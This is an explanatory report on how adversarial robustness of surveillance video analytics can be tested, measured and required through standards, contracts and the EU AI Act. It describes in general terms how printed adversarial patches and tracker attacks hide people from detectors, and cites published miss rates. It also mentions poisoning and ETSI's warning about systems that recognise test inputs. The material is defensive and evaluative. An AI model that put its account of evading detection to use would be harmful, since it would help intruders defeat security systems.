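# Standards and procurement requirements for adversarial robustness testing of machine-vision systems

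## Attacks on machine vision and how robustness to them is measured

Machine vision is the use of software to interpret camera images. In the security trade, it mostly means video analytics (also called video content analysis in standards), which is software that raises alarms or produces counts from camera footage. The core of such software is usually an object detector, a machine-learning model that marks where objects are in an image and labels them as people, vehicles, road signs and so on. These models learn from examples rather than from written rules, and someone who studies a model can often construct an input that makes it fail. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model makes a mistake. An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern placed in the scene for this purpose. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps working when someone manipulates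 its inputs to make it fail.

Few purchasers or regulators require a check of adversarial robustness before a camera system enters service, and specialists disagree about whether they should. Some would require an attack test with a pass mark. Others would require providers to manage the threat but let them choose how. A third group would work on ordinary performance and device security first. Much of the disagreement is about how an attack affects a whole system, as opposed to one model, and about what the published percentages measure.

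### From camera to alarm

Before a guard sees an alarm, an image passes through several stages. The camera's electronics set the exposure, reduce noise and compress the picture. The object detector then proposes boxes around possible objects and gives each a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score below a set threshold. A tracker links the remaining boxes from frame to frame, so that one person walking across a yard counts as one moving object. Finally, an alarm rule compares the tracked objects with something the installer has drawn, such as a line nobody may cross.

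ONVIF's *Analytics Service Specification* (2022), a draft from the industry body that writes common interfaces for network cameras, divides this chain into two parts. An analytics engine turns images into a "scene description", a list of objects with their positions, and a rule engine checks that list against virtual lines and protected areas. The document standardises the interfaces between the parts but not their accuracy. A device may skip frames in which it found nothing, and software that receives an empty frame should assume that the frames after it are also empty until a non-empty one arrives. If an attack prevents an intruder from being detected, the alarm rule therefore receives the same data as it would for an empty yard.

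An attacker can put a pattern on clothing or a sign for the camera to record or, with access to the network, change the pixels after capture. In both cases, the later stages of the system receive only the detector's output. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) point out in their survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, that a missing detection box can suppress an alarm, while boxes around nonexistent objects can flood operators with false alarms.

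The tracker makes attacks on the detector harder because engineers design it partly to compensate for the detector's mistakes. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) analyzed this effect for driving footage. With commonly recommended settings and a camera running at 30 frames a second, the tracker opened a new track only after six consecutive detections and kept an existing one for 60 frames without a match. To erase an object that already had a track, an attack on the detector had to succeed in 60 consecutive frames. Jia and colleagues put the necessary success rate at 98% or more, but even 98% may not be enough. If frames were independent, that rate would produce 60 consecutive misses only about 30% of the time.

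The tracker offers less protection against attacks designed around its own logic. One such attack, by Jia and colleagues, needed only two or three frames on average. For a newer tracker design, *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) gives an example in which one disturbed frame made the system lose the identities of pedestrians, and it had not recovered them fifteen frames later. An intrusion alarm also differs from a car following another car, because an intruder who carries a patch from the moment of entering the picture has no old track to erase and only has to avoid six detections in a row. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which studies pedestrian detectors on roadside and other high-mounted cameras, accordingly treats an unbroken run of missed frames as the condition for defeating a real system.

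### Natural corruption and the worst case

Outdoor cameras fail for innocent reasons all the time. Natural corruption is unintended degradation of an image, such as rain, blur, darkness or camera shake, and it has its own benchmarks. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to a standard set of photographs for image classifiers (models that give one label to a whole picture). They also wrote down how this kind of robustness differs from the adversarial kind. Let f be the model, x an image, y its correct label and P the probability of a correct answer. Robustness to corruption is an average over the corruptions c, weighted by how often each occurs in practice:

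average over c of P[f(c(x)) = y]

Adversarial robustness is a minimum over every change δ that stays within a budget b:

minimum over δ, with size(δ) < b, of P[f(x + δ) = y]

Suppose a model is right on 99 of 100 possible variations of a scene. Its average is 99%. An opponent who can find the hundredth variation and reproduce it brings the score to zero, and further tests in fog would turn that variation up only by luck. (For a patch, the budget is better thought of as the area it covers.)

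*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that the accuracy of several recent detectors fell steadily as synthetic corruption grew more severe, a decline an installer can plan for. The effect of optimised patterns is harder to plan for. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports that, in simulations for thermal cameras, a detector missed 4.65% of rendered people in ordinary clothing, 38.19% in clothing with a random pattern and 86.38% in clothing with an optimised one. The random pattern alone did considerable harm, and optimisation more than doubled the miss rate.

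Some researchers dispute so sharp a division. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial errors and errors under random noise are manifestations of the same phenomenon, so progress on either should bring progress on the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich themselves found that one defence against adversarial examples also made a classifier more robust to common corruptions. However, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) presents evidence that robustness to adversarial changes does not imply robustness to common corruptions. All these results concern classifiers, and Ford and colleagues consider small modifications of an image, so the results are weak evidence about a patch worn in front of a detector. Even if the two error rates do rise and fall together,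 that trend does not give a tester a bound on the worst case.

The effects of weather and attacks can also compound each other. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) found that, across ten image classifiers, noise on top of a patch did more damage than the patch alone. A laboratory that runs weather tests and attack tests separately could miss the joint effect.

### Threat models

A worst case needs limits on the attacker, since an attacker without any could cover the lens. These limits come from the threat model, which is the stated set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

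A digital attack changes the pixels that reach the model, while a physical attack changes the scene and has to work despite the effects of printing, distance, viewing angle, light and the camera's own processing. Many researchers use an intermediate method, pasting a picture of the patch onto recorded images, because it is cheap and easy to repeat. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compared pasted patches with matched photographs of real ones in seven scenes. At close, oblique angles, tests with pasted patches could predict high success where the physical patch almost never worked, because a pasted patch can keep facing the camera while a real one turns with the surface it is attached to.

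The other main difference between attacks is how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack is made with full knowledge of the model and a black-box attack without it, though a black-box attacker may be able to send the model images and see its outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes black-box attacks as the most practical and says that the main reason for analysing white-box attacks is to test a system against worst-case adversaries. An attacker without access to the target can also build the attack on another model and hope that it works on the target. The degree to which it does is called transfer.

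An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence in place. NIST asks for strong adaptive attacks in any evaluation of a defence because researchers have repeatedly published defences that resisted weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. A supplier's report that a protected camera resisted a stock set of patches is therefore weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who knows the defence.

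### How the problem reached surveillance cameras

Adversarial examples predate modern vision models. Researchers demonstrated them on spam filters in 2004, and according to NIST, two groups independently found an effective general method for attacking neural networks in 2013. Later attacks used printed spectacle frames to mislead face recognition and stickers to mislead road-sign classifiers. People vary far more in appearance than stop signs, which always have the same shape and nearly the same colour.

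In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé of KU Leuven in Belgium attacked that harder target with a patch about 40 cm square. They added the patch digitally to photographs of pedestrians and tested YOLOv2, one of a widely used family of fast detectors, on the results. Recall, the share of people found, fell from 100% to 26.46%. A patch of random noise applied the same way lowered it only to 87.14%, so most of the loss came from the pattern rather than from covering part of the body.

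The study measured less than its title suggests. The starting figure was 100% because the researchers used the detector's own output on the clean photographs as ground truth. They presented the result as the share of alarms that a surveillance system would fail to raise, but the experiment included no tracker or alarm rule. They showed the printed patch only in example footage and did not report how often it worked. The patches also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

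Detectors newer than YOLOv2 are still vulnerable to patches made for them. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, attacked eleven recent models, each with a white-box patch made for that model and again applied digitally. YOLO11s, a small recent detector of the same family, missed 78.3% of the people it had detected when the patch was plain grey, and the most resistant of the eleven models missed 9.2%. Clothing patterns that earlier researchers had made against older detectors had no effect on any of the eleven.

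### Detection rate, attack success rate and mAP

Two fractions carry most of the argument about attack tests:

detection rate = people found ÷ people present

attack success rate = people found in clean images but missed under attack ÷ people found in clean images

If a detector finds 920 of the 1,000 people in a test set when the images are clean, and 552 of those 920 under attack, its detection rate falls from 92% to 55.2%. The attack success rate excludes the 80 people the detector missed in the clean images, so it is (920 − 552)/920 = 40%.

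Either figure can be misleading on its own. A second detector that finds 700 people in clean images and 490 under attack has a lower attack success rate, 30%, but it finds fewer people under attack than the first detector.

Published studies also divide by different things. The thermal-camera study counts everyone missed under attack against everyone present. Liang and colleagues count only people whom the model can find behind a grey patch of the same size, which removes the effect of mere covering. If the detector in the example found 880 people behind such a patch, the same experiment would yield any of these results:

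| People in the denominator | Number | Still found under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in clean images | 920 | 552 | 40.0% |
| All people present, as in the thermal-camera study | 1,000 | 552 | 44.8% |
| Found behind a grey patch, as in Liang and colleagues | 880 | 552 | 37.3% |

Confidence thresholds also differ, and a higher threshold makes a person easier to hide. Thys and colleagues used 0.4, Liang and colleagues used 0.5 for the ordinary detectors, and the thermal study used 0.7. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) left success rates out of their comparison, arguing that each paper defines success differently. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) raises a similar objection to frame-by-frame rates in physical tests.

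Nguyen and colleagues used mean average precision (mAP), the usual accuracy score for object detectors. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the object's true box enough, commonly when the area the two boxes share is at least half the area they cover together. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold finds more objects but also produces more false boxes. Average precision summarizes this trade-off across thresholds in one number for one class of object. mAP averages that number over classes and often over stricter and looser overlap requirements, though definitions vary between papers. Unlike the detection rate, mAP accounts for false detections. But an installed camera runs at one threshold, and nobody can calculate from mAP how many intruders it would miss.

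Losses of mAP can also be ambiguous, because they can be given in points or as a percentage of the original score. One white-box attack in that comparison lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 58.1 to 25.8, a loss of 32.3 points or 55.6%. Under a contract that allowed "a loss of at most 40%", the detector would pass if the limit were read as points and fail if it were read as a relative loss.

None of these measures takes account of time. The earlier detector with the 40% attack success rate might feed a tracker that needs six detections in a row at 30 frames a second. If detection in each frame were independent of the others, the patch would raise the average wait for a track from about 0.3 seconds to about 2.6 seconds, and an intruder would set off the alarm slightly late. If the patch instead hid the same people in every frame, the attack success rate would still be 40%, but four in ten of the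 people the system would otherwise have caught would never set off the alarm.

### How a test becomes binding

A standard can specify how to measure something without setting a required result. A test method for patch attacks would specify details such as the patch size, the distance to the camera, the number of people and the attacker's knowledge. A requirement obliges somebody to do something, such as run the test and report the outcome. An acceptance criterion is the result a system must reach to pass. The detector in the example would satisfy a clause that required only a test and a report, but would fail one that capped the attack success rate at 10%.

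*Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, catalogues attack techniques for use in testing, ways to reach a verdict and criteria for when to stop. A test case passes if it reveals no vulnerability and fails if it reveals one. A pass-or-fail verdict is too coarse for object detectors, since even the most resistant model in Liang and colleagues' comparison failed to detect some people, and a determined tester would probably find a failing case for any product on the market. A usable pass mark has to be a rate, and somebody has to choose it. NIST treats the acceptable level of risk as specific to each application. The ETSI report imposes no obligations and covers only the machine-learning component, not how the detector, tracker and alarm rule work together.

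Most technical standards are voluntary, even those with a test method and a pass mark, and they gain force when something else, such as a law or a tender, refers to them. In the European Union, a harmonised standard is one written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to comply with the relevant law, such as the EU AI Act. A manufacturer may take another route, but must then show from its own evidence that the product meets the legal requirement, which is a strong reason to follow the standard. Under a certification scheme, an independent body checks a product against a named standard and issues a certificate, which matters when a law, an insurer or a tender requires it.

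A contract clause is the quickest way to require robustness testing because it needs no legislation, but it is also the narrowest because it binds only the two parties. The buyer names a test method, sets a pass mark and reserves the right to reject a system that falls short. Citing a published document adds only what that document contains. IEC 62676-6, the international standard for testing the performance of video analytics, provides a test of ordinary performance. ETSI's report offers a choice of attack methods, but the buyer still has to set the pass mark.

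## The case for attack tests with fixed measures and pass marks

Two camera suppliers may truthfully report how often an adversarial patch defeats their products, and a buyer may still not know which product is better. One supplier may have tested a pattern from an old research project, and the other a white-box patch made for its own model. They may also have calculated their percentages from different counts of people. Each supplier chooses its own test and has an incentive to choose an easy one. Supporters of a mandatory attack test want the buyer or a regulator to set the attack, the measure and the result a system must reach.

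Without a common score, suppliers also have little reason to improve. Making a detector more resistant takes engineering and computing time, and some methods reduce accuracy on ordinary images, which buyers check. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), an overview report from the two main international standards bodies, known measures against adversarial examples work only to a certain degree. A supplier that uses them anyway can make no claim to customers that a less careful competitor couldn't also make, whereas with a pass mark the competitor would lose the sale.

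A pass mark would also distinguish between existing products. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, YOLO11s would have failed a 50% limit and the most resistant detector would have passed. A buyer could have gained that resistance just by choosing a different model.

A pass mark can be useful even though, as critics often point out, no finite test can show that every attack fails. Safe ratings have had the same limitation for decades. A TL-30 label from Underwriters Laboratories, the US testing company, means that a safe's door resisted a listed set of tools for 30 minutes of working time. The label is useful to a jeweller even though it does not guarantee that the door would hold for longer. Similarly, a pass in a patch test would mean that a stated attack, made with a stated effort, failed at least a stated share of the time.

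### What the published test methods fix

The closest thing to such a test for cameras is IEEE 3129, *Robustness Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Image Recognition Service* (2023). The standard specifies tests with indicators for common corruptions and adversarial attacks, and provides an assessment framework for using those indicators under various settings. Providers, developers and users can run the tests, and so can outside laboratories, which IEEE says would use them to "score individual algorithmic implementations".

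According to its public description, IEEE 3129 specifies robustness requirements, but the description gives no threshold and no formulas for the indicators. It refers to image recognition services and doesn't mention object detection or video. A score for one algorithm would in any case leave out the tracker and the alarm rule. A buyer of video analytics would therefore need to check that the indicators suit a detector before citing the standard in a tender. Few people seem to have reported using it. The OECD's catalogue of AI tools lists no use cases for the standard, although suppliers gain little by submitting one.

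IEEE has a related project under way, *Vulnerability Test for Machine Learning Models for Computer Vision Applications*, which it approved in March 2022. The planned document would define vulnerabilities, metrics and when a tester may stop. It will be a recommended practice, which is less strict than a standard. However, in December 2025 IEEE approved a project from the same committee on industrial machine vision that does include pass marks, with yes/no requirements and thresholds for measures such as false rejects. Thresholds are easier to write for factory inspection because the parts are not designed to deceive the camera.

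The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers neural networks of every kind. Part 1, the 2021 overview, describes three families of methods. Statistical methods measure performance on a data set, formal methods prove a property mathematically, and empirical methods rely on field trials and expert judgement. Part 1 also sets out a six-step workflow in which the tester states the goals and metrics, plans the tests, runs them, analyses the outcome, interprets it and decides whether the system met its objective. If it did not, the tester goes back to an earlier step, and the suggested remedies include changing the metrics and planning the tests again. This is sensible during development, but in a sale the buyer might never hear about the first result.

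Part 3, on statistical methods, comes closer to a pass-or-fail procedure. ISO/IEC's draft of December 2025 requires an organisation to set a threshold before the assessment and justify it in writing. The system counts as robust if its loss of performance, or the share of tests it fails, stays below that threshold. The draft gives no figure, so the organisation derives one from the task, the context and good practice. If it has none at first, it can set one during development, based on a baseline performance evaluation. A supplier could measure its detector, find that it loses 45 points under attack, set the limit at 50 and conform if it justified that limit in writing.

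The draft has two sentences of method on adversarial robustness. The tester counts misclassified inputs under a fixed maximum perturbation and may generate the perturbation by any of several techniques. For performance measures, the draft refers to other documents on classification, regression, clustering, recommendation and language tasks, but to none on object detection. Some of its general rules would still improve a camera test. A tester must examine disturbances separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations, which could reveal the joint effect of image noise and a patch. The draft also recommends rechecking the thresholds when a developer changes a network's numerical precision for new hardware, as camera makers often do to fit a model onto a small chip. Voting on the ISO/IEC draft closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO's catalogue lists ISO/IEC 24029-3 as still under development.

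ETSI's report on security testing has far more about the attacks themselves. It compares 20 techniques for making adversarial examples by the knowledge they need, the computing power they use and how closely the altered image resembles the original. All are digital, and none is a printed patch. ETSI also warns testers to ensure that a system cannot recognise the test examples and behave differently to pass. Any pass mark gives suppliers more reason to game the test this way. Once a sale depends on a known set of images, a supplier can train its detector on them, so a laboratory would have to keep its patches secret or make new ones for each product.

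### What a formal proof would guarantee

A mathematical proof would avoid arguments about which attacks to try. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), Part 2 of the series, explains how to obtain one. The tester writes down an exact model of the network, states the requirement as a mathematical claim and runs a solver or similar tool, which returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

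Imagine a toy detector that sees three pixels, a, b and c, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It reports a person whenever its score is above 1:

score = 2a + b − c

In an image with a = 0.8, b = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the score is 1.9, and the detector reports a person. If an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.2, the most harmful change lowers a and b and raises c, which takes 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8 off the score and leaves 1.1. The detector will therefore report the person in every image within those limits. Sampling could not have proved this, however many altered images the tester tried. If the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.25, the claim is false, because an image with a = 0.55, b = 0.35 and c = 0.55 is a counterexample, with a score of 0.9.

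A patch, by contrast, leaves most of the image alone but can set the pixels it covers to any value. If it blackens only the first pixel, so that a = 0, the score falls to 0.3 and the system no longer detects the person. The proof is still correct, but it covers only changes of up to 0.2, and this change is larger.

A tester could set a new requirement that the detector must still report the person whichever pixel the patch covers and whatever it shows there. Checking this for three pixels takes three short calculations. For a real camera image, the tool would have to consider every position and every possible content of a patch covering perhaps thousands of pixels, in a network much more complicated than one sum. ISO/IEC 24029-2 notes that formal methods can have trouble with scale, and describes the self-attention layers of transformers, a type of network that some recent detectors use,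 as the most difficult part to verify.

More computing power would not be enough to prove that a network withstands a printed patch. Part 2 requires the tester to describe the possible inputs by clearly defined, bounded attributes. This is easy in one of its examples, where a network that recognises a car in a photograph should still recognise it after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. For a patch on a jacket, the description would have to cover folds in the cloth, the printer's colours, sunlight, the lens and the camera's compression. An engineer can approximate these, but the proof then holds only for the approximation.

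Most such proofs are also local, meaning they cover only variations of one starting image. Someone who takes ten seconds to cross a yard appears in 300 frames at 30 frames a second, and each frame would need its own proof. Global proofs, which hold for all inputs, are easier to specify where each input has a meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, than for images, where a single pixel has none. A pass mark for installed cameras therefore has to be a measured rate.

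None of the documents supplies one:

| Document | Status | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 3129 | Standard, 2023 | None in the public description |
| ISO/IEC 24029-1 | Technical report, 2021 | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Standard, 2023 | None; the tester states the property to prove |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft, voting closed April 2026 | The organisation sets its own |
| ETSI TR 104 066 | Technical report, 2024 | None for a whole system; a single test case fails if it reveals a vulnerability |

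All five are voluntary, and their official descriptions mention no law or certification scheme that requires any of them. The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, could gain more legal weight, but it lets the provider choose the test.

### How strong an attacker to assume

A limit of 10% is far harder to meet against an expert who has the model's files than against someone with a pattern from the internet. A new ISO/IEC project, *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, would grade attacks on image recognition by the effort they require. Its scope includes video surveillance, and weapon detection is an example in the proposal.

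The proposal grew out of a practical problem in product certification. Under the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), the international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, a laboratory must search public sources for attacks that might work on the product. This is manageable for ordinary software flaws, but there are too many papers on adversarial attacks to search in the few months that a low-assurance evaluation should take. By the proposal's count, 57 research papers from 2022 to 2024 had "buffer overflow", a classic programming error, in the title, compared with about 2,750 for "adversarial attacks".

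Laboratories narrow such a search by attack potential, a score that adds up points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment. In the general table, a proficient attacker (3 points) who needs up to a week (1), has easy access to the product (1) and uses public information and ordinary equipment (0 for each) scores 5, well inside the lowest band, which ends at 9. An expert (6) who needs a month (4), the same easy access and the product's most closely guarded design data (11) scores 22, in the High band. The table has no entries for factors that matter in attacks on neural networks, such as GPU hours, the number of queries to the model, or white-box access, but the new document would add them.

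The proposal also sketches what a laboratory should try at three levels of risk. For low-risk uses, the laboratory would try black-box attacks that someone with little knowledge of the product or of deep learning could carry out. Where the risk is significant, as with an automated checkout that a shopper could trick into reading an expensive item as a cheap one, it would concentrate on physical attacks already demonstrated in the real world. For high-risk uses such as automated driving, it would assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its defences, and would adapt promising digital attacks to real camera views and lighting.

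The lowest level has a weakness in that it leaves out attacks that require training a model to generate the patch. The reason given is that a casual attacker could not do this, but anyone with a printer can use a working pattern once somebody has published it. Smart-card evaluators deal with this by scoring the effort of discovering an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, and a table for cameras would need the same division.

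The ISO/IEC document, begun in September 2025, is a working draft. It would specify which attacks a laboratory should run, but a buyer of an object detector would still have to set a permitted rate.

### Attack tests in face recognition

Face recognition is the best precedent for attack tests with fixed measures and pass marks. A system that unlocks a phone or checks an identity online is of little use if it accepts a photograph in place of the person. A presentation attack is an attempt to fool a biometric sensor with a fake, such as a mask or a photograph. ISO/IEC 30107-3, first published in 2017 and revised in 2023, sets out how to test for these attacks and report the results.

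The standard groups fakes into "species", each made by the same method. Printed photographs would be one species and silicone masks another. For a component that tries to tell fakes from real faces, it defines two error rates:

attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) = fakes of one species accepted as real ÷ fakes of that species presented

bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) = real faces rejected as fakes ÷ real faces presented

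A related measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), applies to the complete recognition system. It is the share of attacks in which the system accepts the fake as the person it imitates.

Testers calculate APCER separately for each species rather than averaging it over all of them. Suppose a laboratory makes 150 attempts with each of three kinds of fake, and the system accepts no printed photographs, 3 images on a screen and 30 silicone masks. The average error rate is 7.3%, but an attacker would care about the 20% rate for masks. A system that rejects every face is useless but has a perfect APCER, so testers also need BPCER to detect this failure.

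Both rules would also work well for patches. A contract could base a detector's score on its worst result among the listed kinds of attack. Along with the limit on attack success, it could set a minimum detection rate on clean images and a maximum number of false alarms. Without the limit on false alarms, a supplier could pass by lowering the confidence threshold so far that the detector often reported people who weren't there.

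ISO/IEC 30107-3 has no pass mark, but other organisations have added their own. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group whose standards are used for much passwordless login, began certifying biometric components in 2018. Under its first rules, accredited laboratories tested each component with a range of fakes, and the component failed if any one kind of fake succeeded in more than 20% of attempts. iBeta, a US test laboratory, issues letters of conformance at levels based on the attacker's resources. At the first level, testers may spend about eight hours and 30 dollars on each kind of fake. A customer can ask for such a letter or certificate in a tender without any expertise in these attacks.

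The 2017 edition of NIST's digital identity guidelines, which US federal agencies follow, recommended that a biometric system stop at least 90% of attacks of each relevant type. The guidelines required testing to follow ISO/IEC 30107-3 but did not require the 90%, so an agency could buy a system that fell short of it. The 2025 edition expresses its limit as a maximum IAPAR.

This history supports a modest argument for pass marks. A neutral test method came first, and certifiers and public bodies then added limits that they could revise. Nobody had to calculate the correct level of risk before starting, and 20% and 90% are round numbers. It is harder to show that the limits improved products, because sensors and software were improving over the same years anyway.

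The biometric tests cover only presentation attacks, in which a fake is held up to the camera. An attacker who controls the phone or computer can bypass the camera and feed a false picture straight into the software. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, a proposed further test document, covers this second route and leaves presentation attacks to the 30107 series. Video analytics systems can be attacked by the same two routes, so a buyer who requires only a patch test would not learn how the system handles footage altered on the network.

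### Masks and patches

A mask works by resembling a face, so its success does not depend much on which company wrote the software. A laboratory can therefore keep one set of masks and photographs and try them on every product. An optimised patch, which resembles nothing in particular, exploits what one model happened to learn and may not work on another.

This difference is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to copy the biometric schemes directly. A laboratory that tested only with a stock of old clothing patterns would have passed all eleven detectors in Liang and colleagues' comparison, although patches made for those models did hide people from them. How well attacks transfer between models varies with the detector and the attack, but a stock collection is too weak to be the sole basis for a pass mark. ETSI's report is more hopeful, saying that attacks transfer between models with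 different architectures and training data and that this makes a database of adversarial examples worth building. The research it cites mostly concerns small digital changes that mislead classifiers, so Liang and colleagues' direct comparison is better evidence for patches and detectors.

The laboratory can standardise the method of making the patch instead of its pattern. The test would specify the patch's size and position, the attacker's access to the model, the optimisation method and the computing time, and the laboratory would then make a new patch for each product. Biometric testers already do something similar. They define a "species" of fake by how it is made, and they make each mask to copy the face of a particular enrolled person.

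A fixed test procedure for patches would cost more to follow. A white-box test requires the supplier to hand over its model or let the laboratory work on the supplier's premises, and many suppliers do not own the detector inside their product. A black-box test avoids this, but it needs many queries and may find a weaker attack, which makes the product look more robust than it is. Either way, the result applies to only one version of the model. A software update can change the result, so the certificate would need a rule about when to test again.

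Test results also depend on the laboratory's skill. Two laboratories can follow the same recipe and produce patches of different strength, because optimisation starts from random values and involves many small choices. A supplier that fails at one laboratory could try another. Certifiers can limit this by requiring every laboratory to attack the same reference detector before testing products, and by refusing to accredit any laboratory whose patches are clearly weaker than the rest. They would also have to revise the recipe more often than a list of masks, because a better way of optimising patches can be shared as a file, while a better mask takes materials and craft to make.

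These reasons favor a narrow test, repeated often. A scheme could start with one white-box patch attack, with fixed patch size and attack effort, and a pass mark that some current detectors already meet. The test would miss many attacks, but it would give buyers comparable figures and prevent suppliers from choosing an easier attack.

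## The case for a general duty to manage attacks, with the test left to the provider

Any fixed patch test goes out of date because attackers can try new patterns at any time, and European standards bodies work slowly. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, which write most European technical standards outside telecommunications, for a set of standards on high-risk AI systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of these standards, on quality management, by October 2026.

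Supporters of a general duty argue that a law should name the threat, make the provider responsible for managing it, and let the provider choose the tests and defences. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The duty covers stronger attacks as soon as they are published, whereas under a fixed test, a supplier certified against last year's attack might have no reason to act until the test is revised.

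Cameras also differ too much for one test. *Lost in Vagueness*, a 2025 study of robustness assessment, argues that a system's robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand and where it operates. A printed pattern on a shirt is a sensible test for a camera that sees people from the front, but a poor one for a people counter on the ceiling, which sees mostly hair and shoulders, or for a thermal camera, which records heat and may not register the ink. The study proposes layered standards that take account of context, so it supports using different tests but not necessarily leaving them to the provider, since someone else could write them.

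Suppliers can also tune their products to a fixed test. Even if the laboratory makes new patches for each product, a supplier that knows their size and position can train its detector on similar ones, and the detector may improve only on the test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the official emissions test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully controlled emissions only while the test ran. A camera supplier could tune its product to the test without cheating, because training on a known test is ordinary engineering.

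The best protection may also lie outside the detector. Suppose a patch hides 62% of the people a camera would otherwise detect. The provider cannot lower that figure without losing accuracy on ordinary images, so it adds a fence sensor that catches nine intruders in ten. If the two devices fail independently, 6.2% of these people get past both. A competitor sells a detector with an attack success rate of 40% and no fence sensor. If the attack success rate of the detector alone is limited to 50%, the first product fails and the second passes, although the second lets through more than six times as many intruders. Supporters of pass marks could reply that the laboratory should test the whole installation, but the result would then apply only to that site.

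### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the most important law of this kind. Article 15(1) requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The article does not specify an attack success rate or a test method.

Deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity, in paragraph 5, although researchers may expect to find adversarial robustness under "robustness", in paragraph 4. Paragraph 4 concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, such as a camera failing in fog, and mentions backup systems as one remedy. Partly because of such confusion, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) sets out to connect the legal terms with those of machine-learning research. The split also causes a practical problem, because separate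 committees are writing the standards for the two paragraphs, while noise and an adversarial patch can do more damage together than the patch alone.

Paragraph 5 begins with an unconditional sentence. High-risk systems must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Paragraph 5 then lists the weaknesses particular to AI that those solutions must address "where appropriate":

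- data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, for instance so that a detector learns to ignore anyone with a certain badge;
- model poisoning, which does the same through a ready-made component that the developer builds on;
- adversarial examples or model evasion, which include the patches in this dispute;
- confidentiality attacks, such as copying the model, which would give a black-box attacker the knowledge for a white-box attack;
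- model flaws.

The provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for each of these attacks. To prevent an attack with a patch, the provider might train the detector to resist it. To detect one, the system might flag a person whose track vanishes in the middle of a yard. A guard could respond by checking the live picture. The provider could later resolve the problem by retraining the model, while a second sensor would limit the harm in the meantime.

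The words "where appropriate" qualify the list of measures, not the duty to be resilient. A provider whose camera inspects bottles inside a locked factory could reasonably decide that nobody will hold an adversarial patch in front of it. A provider of border cameras could hardly claim the same, since people who want to cross unseen have an obvious motive. In less clear cases, the provider makes the first judgement, and an authority or court may later disagree. Providers will be tempted to cite a lack of reported attacks on their cameras, which is poor evidence when the purpose of an attack is to prevent an alarm.

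Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". An attack success rate would be one such metric, but the Commission has no duty to turn a benchmark for it into a pass mark.

### Which cameras the Act reaches

Most security cameras fall outside Article 15. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that certain EU laws require an outside body to assess, or if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, explain how to apply the list. They are not binding, and the final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

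Annex III covers the common uses of machine vision unevenly:

| System | Probable classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Face identification in a crowd | High-risk where lawful | Annex III lists remote biometric identification |
| Face check of one claimed identity | Outside that entry | The entry excludes verification |
| Intrusion detection at a warehouse | Not high-risk | No entry covers ordinary site security |
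| Intrusion detection at a power station | Depends on its function | High-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity |
| Crowd counting | Usually not high-risk | Counting people does not identify them |
| Traffic cameras | Depends on their function | High-risk if they are a safety component in managing road traffic |
| Border surveillance that detects people | High-risk when used by or for public authorities | Annex III lists detecting people in border control |

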